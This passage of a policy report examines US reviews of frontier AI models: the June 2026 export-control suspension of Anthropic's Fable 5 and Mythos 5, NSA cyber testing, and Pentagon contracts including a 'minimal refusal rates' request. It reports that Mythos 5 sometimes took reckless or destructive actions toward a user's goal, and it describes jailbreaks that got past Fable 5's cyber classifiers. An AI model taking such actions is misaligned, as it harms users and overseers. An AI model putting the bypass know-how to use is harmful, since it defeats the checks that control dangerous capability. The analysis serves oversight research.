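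Even a strong court case may do little to help a company that wants to launch next week, because litigation takes time and agencies can use export controls or withhold contracts in the meantime. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested in mid-June, before the GPT-5.6 announcement, that the action against Anthropic might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The OpenAI episode fits that prediction, though OpenAI's delay was much milder than the action against Anthropic and followed a request.

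The critics are right that the government exercised the kind of influence over GPT-5.6 that a licensing authority would have. The evidence is weaker for their larger claim that a settled licensing system exists. That evidence comes mainly from two companies during one summer, before the framework was complete, and the government treated the two very differently. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve. If he is right, a developer cannot use one decision to predict what the government will require in the next.

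Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August to explain how it judges a model's national security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. MeriTalk reported that they argued a predictable review process needs a statute. A statute could state what officials decide and which version of a model their decision covers, neither of which the order states.

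### What permission could carry over

According to the administration, the review grants no permission that could extend to an altered version of a model. A developer shows the government the model, receives any comments officials choose to make, and releases it without needing their approval.

Even if the critics are right that the green light for GPT-5.6 was in effect a permission, it was permission for OpenAI to launch a commercial product to the public. Officials would have had to weigh what millions of strangers could do with that product with its safeguards in place. A classified network has fewer and better-known users, but the model on it may have looser safeguards and access to secret data. Permission for the public launch does not settle whether that arrangement is acceptable, and the Pentagon's authorizing official would still have to accept the risk of running the model there.

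Conditions would narrow the permission further. De Mooy wants every review to end with written reasons and one of a fixed list of outcomes, including "proceed with conditions". If officials had cleared a model because its filters stopped most hacking requests, the clearance would not cover a version without those filters, even if the weights were identical. Because the administration has published no reasons for clearing GPT-5.6, outsiders cannot tell whether its consent had such conditions.

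The military could also use a model that had no clearance, because Section 3 concerns releases by developers and does not limit what the Pentagon may use. If the Pentagon had authorized it, a model that the government asked a company to hold back from the public could already be running on a classified network.

The NSA's benchmark results, which are evidence about cyber capability, are a better candidate for carrying over to a military version. They could do so under the same conditions as CAISI's capability findings. Like those findings, they would not show whether the model gives an intelligence analyst correct answers.

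### The National Security Agency's double role

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that installs models on classified networks also judges, through the NSA's director, which models have dangerous cyber capabilities. The NSA itself reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos.

There is a good case for giving the agency this work, because its staff work on both attack and defence and can judge whether an attack that works in a test would work against a defended target. Few civilian testers have that experience. In 2024, NSA specialists helped CAISI's predecessor judge how realistic its cyber tasks were.

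Secrecy also has a purpose. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models on them, and the scores would stop measuring real ability. Published questions might also reveal which weaknesses the United States knows about. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret. She compares the review with export controls, where for decades the government has published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, but kept its assessment methods classified. A similar approach would let developers know whether the rules applied to them without revealing how the government tests.

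The arrangement could even help findings reach the people who need them, because the NSA is part of the department that runs the military version, while CAISI's results have to come from the Commerce Department. But nothing in section 3 requires the NSA to send its results to the official who authorizes a particular network.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The director must consult CISA and two White House officials, who can object but have no veto, and all of them work for the same president. The Federation proposes independent assessors but would leave the final decision to government agencies whose staff hold security clearances.

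The objection is stronger because the department has an interest in using the models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that six days after the order, a presidential memo pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with its developers. People under that pressure may not look hard for reasons to slow down.

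A designation under section 3 only makes early access possible and neither permits nor forbids military use. The Pentagon therefore does not need a favourable result before it can deploy a model, which makes the conflict less serious than it would otherwise be. The agency has little reason to understate a model's abilities, but it may have a reason to designate too many models, since each designation could bring early access to another model.

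A greater danger for the officer on the classified network is that colleagues will take a good result on the NSA's tests as general assurance about a model, when the tests measure only how much it could help an attacker. Outsiders would normally notice this mistake, but they cannot see the tests. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He cited the leadership of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which includes Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael.

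## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026, have the same weights. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations. In the three weeks after their release, the government suspended both models and then cleared them at different times for different users. This commercial case was about export controls and did not concern the Pentagon's use of either model.

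### What differs between the two

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model and work on rival frontier models. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant classifiers. At launch, it was available only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software, and Anthropic was preparing similar access for vetted biologists.

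The cyber screen works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Even in the public product, what happens after a block depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, the blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default but can choose the same fallback.

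Mythos 5 keeps the refusals it learned in training, although Anthropic often describes it as having no safeguards. In a test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas, with no system prompt, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, a page of instructions, raised Fable 5's score to 98.51%, roughly halving its harmful responses.

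Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards soon after release but kept the product's name. The day after release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced its safeguard against work on rival models with one that passes such requests to an Opus model, and had rewritten the matching parts of the system card.

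### Which version each test covered

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to learn what the underlying model could do, and Fable 5 to learn what the public would get. Some of the most important results came from other models. Experts looking for biological and chemical dangers mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version, which Anthropic did not directly compare with the final model but expected to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities. Most outside testers of the cyber safeguards attacked similar ones on Opus 4.8.

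| Evaluation | Version tested | What a reader has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber capability tests | Final Mythos 5, classifiers off | For Fable 5, that the classifiers catch nearly all such work |
| UK AISI's cyber capability tests | Early versions of Mythos 5 | That later training changed little |
| Biological and chemical red-teaming | Earlier helpful-only version | That its abilities match the final model's |
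| Harmful and harmless requests | Both products | That prompts and classifiers have not changed since early June |
| Public competition to break the cyber safeguards | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | That they work as well on Fable 5 |
| UK AISI's test of the cyber safeguards | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Nothing, until Anthropic changes them |
| Misaligned behaviour | Mainly Mythos 5 | That the same weights behave alike in Fable 5 |

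Anthropic stated the last of these assumptions in its launch announcement, where it reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model was the same. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. A classifier that detects hacking does little to prevent this, so Fable 5 probably has the same fault. But when the classifiers trigger in the app, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a Fable 5 user there is dealing with a mixture of two models.

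### What the model can do without the classifiers

One cyber test used crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser. The model had to turn a crash into a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw behind the crash. It worked in a simplified copy of part of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Another test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, and Mythos 5 gained full control of the engine on more than half of them.

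UK AISI found that early versions of the model took over a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts but failed to take over a simulated industrial control system. The networks had no human defenders, so the results apply more to small, poorly protected organisations than to well-guarded ones.

In biology, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet its threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The strongest evidence came from an exercise on protecting crops. With the model's help, two of three teams led by general biologists outperformed all three led by plant disease specialists. Each team had 16 hours to produce plans that graders thought would otherwise take 40 to 95 working days. But the exercise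 had only six teams, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5. It inferred from how consistently the classifiers triggered that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. The Firefox results give a rough idea of how much this inference depends on the classifiers. If they hand a share *c* of attempts to Opus 4.8 and let the rest through, Fable 5's success rate is about:

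*c* × 8.8% + (1 − *c*) × 88.4%

If the classifiers catch 99% of attempts, Fable 5 succeeds 9.6% of the time. If a jailbreak gets half the attempts through, the rate is 48.6%, and if it gets all of them through, Fable 5 performs like Mythos 5. Real attacks are less clear-cut, because a classifier may block a task only after the model has done part of it. On the Chrome test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic's inference is therefore more convincing for complete attacks than for their early steps.

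### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then reported finding a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received the order at 5:21 pm and was disabling both models for all customers. The company later explained that it had no reliable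 way to check users' nationality in real time.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) noted that export law normally governs transfers of technology, whereas this order targeted mere use. When a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server, the model doesn't leave the country. A customer that had lost access sued on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

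Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that their foreign employees could use it too. Fable 5 stayed blocked. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

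Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described access for a set of approved US organisations and continuing talks with the government about the programme's other domestic and foreign partners. Access to the model therefore remained limited after the formal licence requirement ended.

### The government's reasons and the reply

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials also feared users could get around the safeguards. The two concerns are related, because a foreign intelligence service could presumably open a Fable 5 account more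 easily than it could get into Glasswing. But the letter contained no technical evidence.

Four House members from both parties asked for that evidence on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which evaluations supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction.

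Anthropic replied that the capability was already available elsewhere. It tested several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic described this as routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked only because it had set them to be very cautious.

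Security professionals made a similar case in an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They accepted that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but argued that other tools could do the same, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. The letter began with 54 signatories and later had more than 100. One security executive told SC Media that the restriction would limit defenders while attackers kept using other models.

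Although Anthropic ran the tests itself, they are good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence about what else someone might have obtained. Bypassing Opus 4.8's safeguards gives access only to Opus 4.8, but a broad enough bypass of Fable 5's gives access to Mythos 5. The government could reasonably worry about such a bypass even if the first demonstration was trivial.

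UK AISI's results lie between the two positions. Its testers got answers to individual hacking questions within a few hours, and after about two more days they sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably make it complete a long attack, and they were still working when Anthropic released the model. A jailbreak had therefore made Fable 5 behave more like Mythos 5 on some requests, but nobody had shown that it could do so on all of them. This seems like weak grounds for shutting off a product worldwide, unless the government had evidence it has not published.

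### What the government's permission applied to

For four days, the government allowed Mythos 5 but blocked Fable 5, which had the same weights and stronger safeguards. Shared weights would have justified treating the two products alike, and judging them only by the strength of their safeguards would have brought Fable 5 back first. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Most of Mythos 5's classifiers were off, so the main safeguard was limiting access to a list of partners.

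The government was therefore judging the model together with its safeguards and its users. Fable 5 had strong filters, but people around the world could try to break them, while Mythos 5 had weaker filters and users known to Anthropic and the government. This is a defensible way to judge risk, but permission for one combination of model, safeguards and users then gives little support for permitting another, even when both use the same weights.

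Favourable tests had not prevented Fable 5's shutdown either. Before the model's release, the US government, UK AISI and private testers worked with Anthropic and together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards from both before and after the shutdown and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's favourable finding evidently did not bind the rest of the Commerce Department.

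### The restored model and its successors

Fable 5 returned in July with an additional classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new configuration also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Only the safeguards had changed and needed retesting, and CAISI tested them.

Nobody had published what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. On the day of the partial relaxation, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. Lutnick later said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

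His letter lifting the controls listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. In the earlier letter, he had reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

By its own account, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to share any new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak, so that officials can test them independently. Neither promise would cover a version built for one customer with the same capabilities and deliberately looser safeguards, because the first applies to more capable models and the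 second to fixes for broken safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards. It is unclear whether the government conducted a new review of this model. Anthropic presented it as an advance in coding and problem-solving, so the June promise gives some reason to think the government had early access, but it doesn't show that any testing took place. The earlier safeguard results would be a poor substitute because the probes in the cyber screen read the internal activity of a particular model. A new model needs new probes, and someone has to test how well they work. Anthropic now sells a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

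### Proposals for reform

The shutdown led to several proposals for a more predictable process. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model, and the department's export-control bureau to act only on a written finding from CAISI. In an emergency, officials would have to find broad, ongoing harm and inform Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The Atlantic Council recognises that if testing is connected with enforcement, companies may stop showing CAISI their models because what they disclose can be used to shut them down.

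Rasser proposes that Congress create a review agency with a range of remedies. The agency might respond to a narrow jailbreak by requiring a repair and monitoring, and to a more serious one by requiring the developer to limit who can use the model. It would have 72 hours to check an emergency claim against the results of its earlier tests. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule him.

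Rasser's proposal comes closest to reviewing a model's configuration, because most of his remedies would change the model's safeguards or who can use it, without changing its weights. But a 72-hour check works only if the agency's earlier results apply to the version in dispute. None of the three proposals specifies when a change to a model's safeguards should lead to a new test.

### What the case can show about military use

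Neither the order nor its lifting concerned a model on a classified network. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The June events don't show how a military official decides whether to authorize a system, or how reliable either product would be in military work.

They do show that two products with the same weights can need separate decisions. An official considering a version with few classifiers would learn more from the Mythos 5 capability tests than from the public clearance of Fable 5. The military could not rely on the Mythos 5 clearance either, since it applied to named organisations that use the model for cyber defence.

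The case for releasing Fable 5 commercially also relied on Anthropic's ability to respond to problems after release. The company kept customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It switched both models off in an evening and had a new classifier ready in under three weeks. Anthropic has no such control over models on the Pentagon's networks. If reviewers find a jailbreak tolerable because the developer will fix it quickly, that finding would not apply to those models.

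Anthropic expected no important change in the model's tendencies in government use, but it based this on "a few very lightweight assessments". It said that its limited view of how governments use its models made it harder to test them realistically before deployment. For better tests, the Pentagon would have to tell Anthropic more about how it uses the model or run the tests itself.

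## Pentagon contracts: who may change a model's safety settings

The Pentagon has published very little about the terms on which it gets AI models, and much of what outsiders know comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept, a news site, sued the department under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described the records in September. They cover July 2025 deals in which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototype AI tools for the military for up to $200 million. The tools now on the classified networks are based on those prototypes.

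In one of the documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses. That model would differ from the public product by design, so a review of the public product's safeguards would reveal little about it.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The phrase appears in P00003, an updated OpenAI contract that expanded the 2025 deal. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a custom version of OpenAI's technology that would refuse its requests as rarely as possible. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day.

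OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to the phrase. OpenAI's spokesperson said the released file appeared to be an earlier draft from the department. According to the spokesperson, OpenAI rejected the wording, the department agreed to remove it, and the signed contract does not contain it.

That account is hard to reconcile with how the government released the file. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts only, excluding drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the file was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then told Biddle that there might be "stray voltage" between the released records and the executed contract.

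One possible innocent explanation is that the parties signed a later text under the same number and an official released the wrong file. Publishing the signed text would settle the matter. OpenAI said in its denial that the department proposed the wording, so the request itself is not in dispute.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has delivered such a model. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the later agreement still mentions "mission models" but is heavily redacted. The name suggests models adapted for military work, but these would not necessarily refuse fewer requests than the public version. Spending records don't settle this either. In HigherGov's procurement data on the OpenAI agreement (*HQ08832590012*), the possible end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and the potential value rose by one dollar. An amendment that completely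 changed a model's safeguards could change these records just as little.

It is also unclear which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce. Suppose that a model ought to decline 2 of every 100 requests on a military network. It refuses 95% of those and, by mistake, 10% of the other 98. Its overall refusal rate is:

0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.7%

If OpenAI cut the mistaken refusals to 1%, the overall rate would fall to 2.9%, and the model would still refuse as many of the bad requests as before. Most of the remaining refusals would be ones the model should make, and OpenAI could get near zero only by removing those too. "Minimal" could mean either a 2.9% rate or a rate near zero, and the difference matters a great deal for safety.

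Retraining the model to change its safety settings would put CAISI's capability findings in doubt, whereas loosening a classifier would affect only the findings about safeguards.

### The agreements for the classified networks

The War Department's 1 May 2026 announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies are to provide resources to deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". In the announcement, the department praises developers who "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions. The announcement contains nothing about safety settings, who may change them, or testing. It also gives no prices or date for when the models would be available, as Breaking Defense noted.

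The eight companies have different roles. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the effort, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, as distinct from model suppliers. When one company's model runs on another's cloud, either company or the Pentagon could be running the filters, and the announcement does not indicate which.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the contracts in July. Warren (2026) wrote that despite earlier requests from Congress, the department had disclosed nothing of substance about them beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether the department had offered any of them narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. She also asked how the department compares the accuracy of rival models for a given task and how it checks AI-generated targeting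 information. Answers to these last two questions would help the officer on the classified network more than most of what CAISI has published.

The Pentagon also intends to extend GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work, to both classified levels. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, described the plan in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August. All three have cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns data protection and is not evidence about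 how often a model refuses or makes mistakes.

The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil, the military product on the platform, as a familiar commercial experience "tailored to warfighter needs". It includes custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. If the same feature reaches the classified networks, ordinary users will change part of the configuration every day, regardless of the contract's terms on safety settings.

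### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published in February 2026 and updated on 2 March, quotes some clauses of the company's contract for classified work and paraphrases the rest. The quoted clauses are better evidence because they presumably bind both sides, while outsiders cannot check the paraphrases against the contract.

The quoted clauses mostly govern how the department uses the system. The department may use it "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The March update added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported the next day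 that the two sides had agreed to adjust the contract but had not formally signed the new language.

The quoted clauses don't settle who may change the safety settings, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's description. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the classifiers and other protections around the model. It also says that it runs the models in the cloud, does not install them on devices in the field, and is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models.

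OpenAI says its setup lets it verify independently that the military respects its limits, which implies that it can see at least some of how the military uses the models. Engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI does not explain that phrase, which could mean that the researchers read prompts or only that they give advice when asked. OpenAI also accepts, in its undated principles for national security work, that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

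| Question | Contract text that OpenAI has quoted | OpenAI's own description |
|---|---|---|
| What may the military use the model for? | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions |
| Who may change the safety settings? | No clause quoted | OpenAI, with full discretion |
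| Can OpenAI's staff see how the military uses it? | No clause quoted | Cleared staff are in the loop, and OpenAI can verify that its limits hold |
| Does a change require a new evaluation? | Testing before deployment, but only for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems | No commitment to repeat tests after a change |

If the description is accurate, OpenAI can repair a broken filter on a classified network, which Anthropic could not do for the Claude models it had handed over. But full discretion over its safeguards would also let OpenAI relax a classifier at the Pentagon's request without breaking any term it has published, and no published term would require it to tell CAISI. Even routine classifier updates would gradually make the running system differ from the tested version.

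The testing requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" to ensure that systems work as intended in realistic conditions. Such testing would help establish whether a system is reliable, which CAISI's reviews leave open. But the directive presumably would not cover an assistant that summarises intelligence reports, even if officers rely on the summaries to choose targets.

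OpenAI argues that its limits would survive a change of policy because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The quoted text supports this for the directive, which it cites by date. The ban on directing autonomous weapons is less secure, because it applies wherever policy "requires human control" and the text doesn't specify a dated version of that policy. Other parts of the contract may protect the ban from a policy change, but The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that neither side had released the contract.

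All of these statements also predate the May agreements. In March, OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. Warren asked whether the May language was the same as February's, so even a senator who follows the subject could not tell whether OpenAI's description was still current.

### Google and xAI

Much less is public about Google and xAI. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to hand over the other companies' equivalents of OpenAI's classified-network contract. xAI reached a separate deal in February to put Grok into classified systems, and Warren asked how its terms differed from the terms agreed in May. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether Google or xAI keeps its own safeguards on the classified versions, whether their staff can see how the military uses the models, or whether a change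 in safety settings leads to a new test.

OpenAI claimed that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI named no company, offered no evidence, and was defending its own contract against heavy criticism at the time, so the claim is weak evidence about Google and xAI.

Under the 2025 contracts, all four developers were to run exercises for the Pentagon to forecast the risks of upcoming models, according to an excerpt from the Intercept article on the site of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that developers can forecast such risks as well as claimed in the contracts. The exercises could still help developers pass on what they have learned about a model. But the forecasts come from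 the companies selling the models, and forecasting the risks of the next model doesn't replace testing the one already installed.

It is also unclear how the Pentagon tested the models before buying them. When the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the four awards, it emphasised faster adoption (CDAO, 2025). DefenseScoop then asked whether and how the office had vetted the models for military use. A defence official described what the awards were for but did not fully answer the question.

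### The January 2026 strategy and its deadline

Some of the hurry comes from Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also directs officials to write "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended in early July.

Thirty days is a short time for the Pentagon and the company hosting the model to install it on a closed network, run their security tests and obtain an official's authorization to operate. If the military version has its own safeguards or tools, someone has to test those too. Rerunning an automated set of questions might take a few days if the department had prepared it in advance. A new exercise with analysts or weapons specialists would probably take much longer, because somebody has to design the tasks and find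 qualified people to judge the results.

Khlaaf criticized the 2025 awards in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, saying that testing and risk assessment normally take significantly longer than the contracts allowed. She also noted that the Pentagon had cut its office for operational testing in half.

The 30-day deadline makes officials more tempted to rely on earlier reviews. CAISI or the NSA may have tested a model before its release, and those findings are available from the first day, but they may concern a version with different safeguards.

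In practice the department has sometimes moved much more slowly. It announced in early February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, according to Edwards, and users got it at the end of August. But adding a new supplier is harder than replacing an existing supplier's model with a newer one, so later updates may come closer to the target.

The "any lawful use" language means the supplier cannot object under the contract to a lawful use, but it does not change how the model behaves. A model trained to refuse questions about explosives will still refuse an army engineer whose contract permits the question. A customer that has won the right to every lawful use therefore has a good reason to ask for fewer refusals next.

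### Models the department can alter itself

Michael called the use of open-source suppliers "a new effort" for the department and said it was irresponsible to depend on any one partner. Of the companies in the group, only Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up Nvidia backs, are associated with open-weight models.

OpenAI says the Pentagon has to ask the developer to change the safeguards on a model like OpenAI's, but the Pentagon can change an open-weight model's safeguards itself. Its engineers can fine-tune the model on military examples, train away its refusals, replace its system prompt and decide whether to run a classifier, and the developer and CAISI may never find out. The difference between safety settings and trained behaviour also matters less for an open-weight model, because the department can change both.

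Open weights have advantages for testing. The department can record a digital fingerprint of the weights and test that exact file as often as it likes. It can keep using an old version it trusts after the developer has replaced it. It can keep a copy from before its own fine-tuning and run the same test on both, which is the most direct way to find out what the fine-tuning changed. Open weights also remove one of the worries Michael had raised about Anthropic, because no supplier can alter the model remotely.

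The disadvantage is that the department takes on work that a commercial developer would otherwise do. If it retrains a model to refuse less, it has to find any side effects itself, and the developer's published tests no longer describe the altered model. The framework under Executive Order 14409 leaves out open models, so the department may not have an NSA review to start from either.

Reflection is an extreme case because, as Warren noted in July, it had yet to release any AI model publicly. Warren also asked what criteria the department had used to choose it. Outsiders have no public test results or public version to compare with a military version. CAISI may have tested an unreleased model, but it has not announced doing so.

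### The dispute with Anthropic over limits

Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, where some users accessed Claude through Maven, a toolkit from the contractor Palantir. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for every purpose its leaders considered lawful.

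Both refusals were about what the customer could do with the model. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post based on public and private sources, reports that Anthropic's 2025 contract had contained limits on use and that Hegseth's department had signed it. It also reports that Claude Gov kept its trained refusals and had classifiers that could block requests, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. This account contradicts OpenAI's suggestion that its rivals relied mainly on usage policies.

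But the blogger's account also conflicts with the record in Anthropic's lawsuit. According to the district court, Claude Gov's monitor could score prompts but not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the prompts. The two accounts may describe different installations or periods. Where they conflict, the court record deserves more weight, because the government did not rebut it and some of the blogger's sources are private.

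After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a status usually reserved for foreign companies that threaten national security. President Trump set a six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's products. Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. In April a federal appeals court denied Anthropic's motion to lift the designation. In late August a district judge ruled for Anthropic and found the designation and the actions against the company "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported.

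The August ruling limits how the government may punish a supplier, but it does not by itself require the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. By then the department had eight other suppliers. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, and she accuses the department of using the other suppliers as leverage. For now, who sets the limits probably depends more on bargaining power than on the courts.

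OpenAI got a Pentagon contract even though its own three limits include Anthropic's two. The clauses OpenAI has quoted tie those two limits largely to existing law and department policy, which the Pentagon could accept because it already has to follow them. Anthropic wanted the limits to apply even to uses the law permitted.

### Should a military model refuse less?

A company that sells a chatbot to the public worldwide cannot tell a bomb-disposal officer from a bomb-maker, so it has to refuse some questions from both. The military knows who its users are. They log in with an identity card and can be prosecuted for misuse, and those on classified networks have security clearances. Much of their legitimate work also concerns explosives, cyberattacks and pathogens, which public filters screen for.

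A safeguard should block a request when the expected harm of answering is greater than the expected cost of refusing:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

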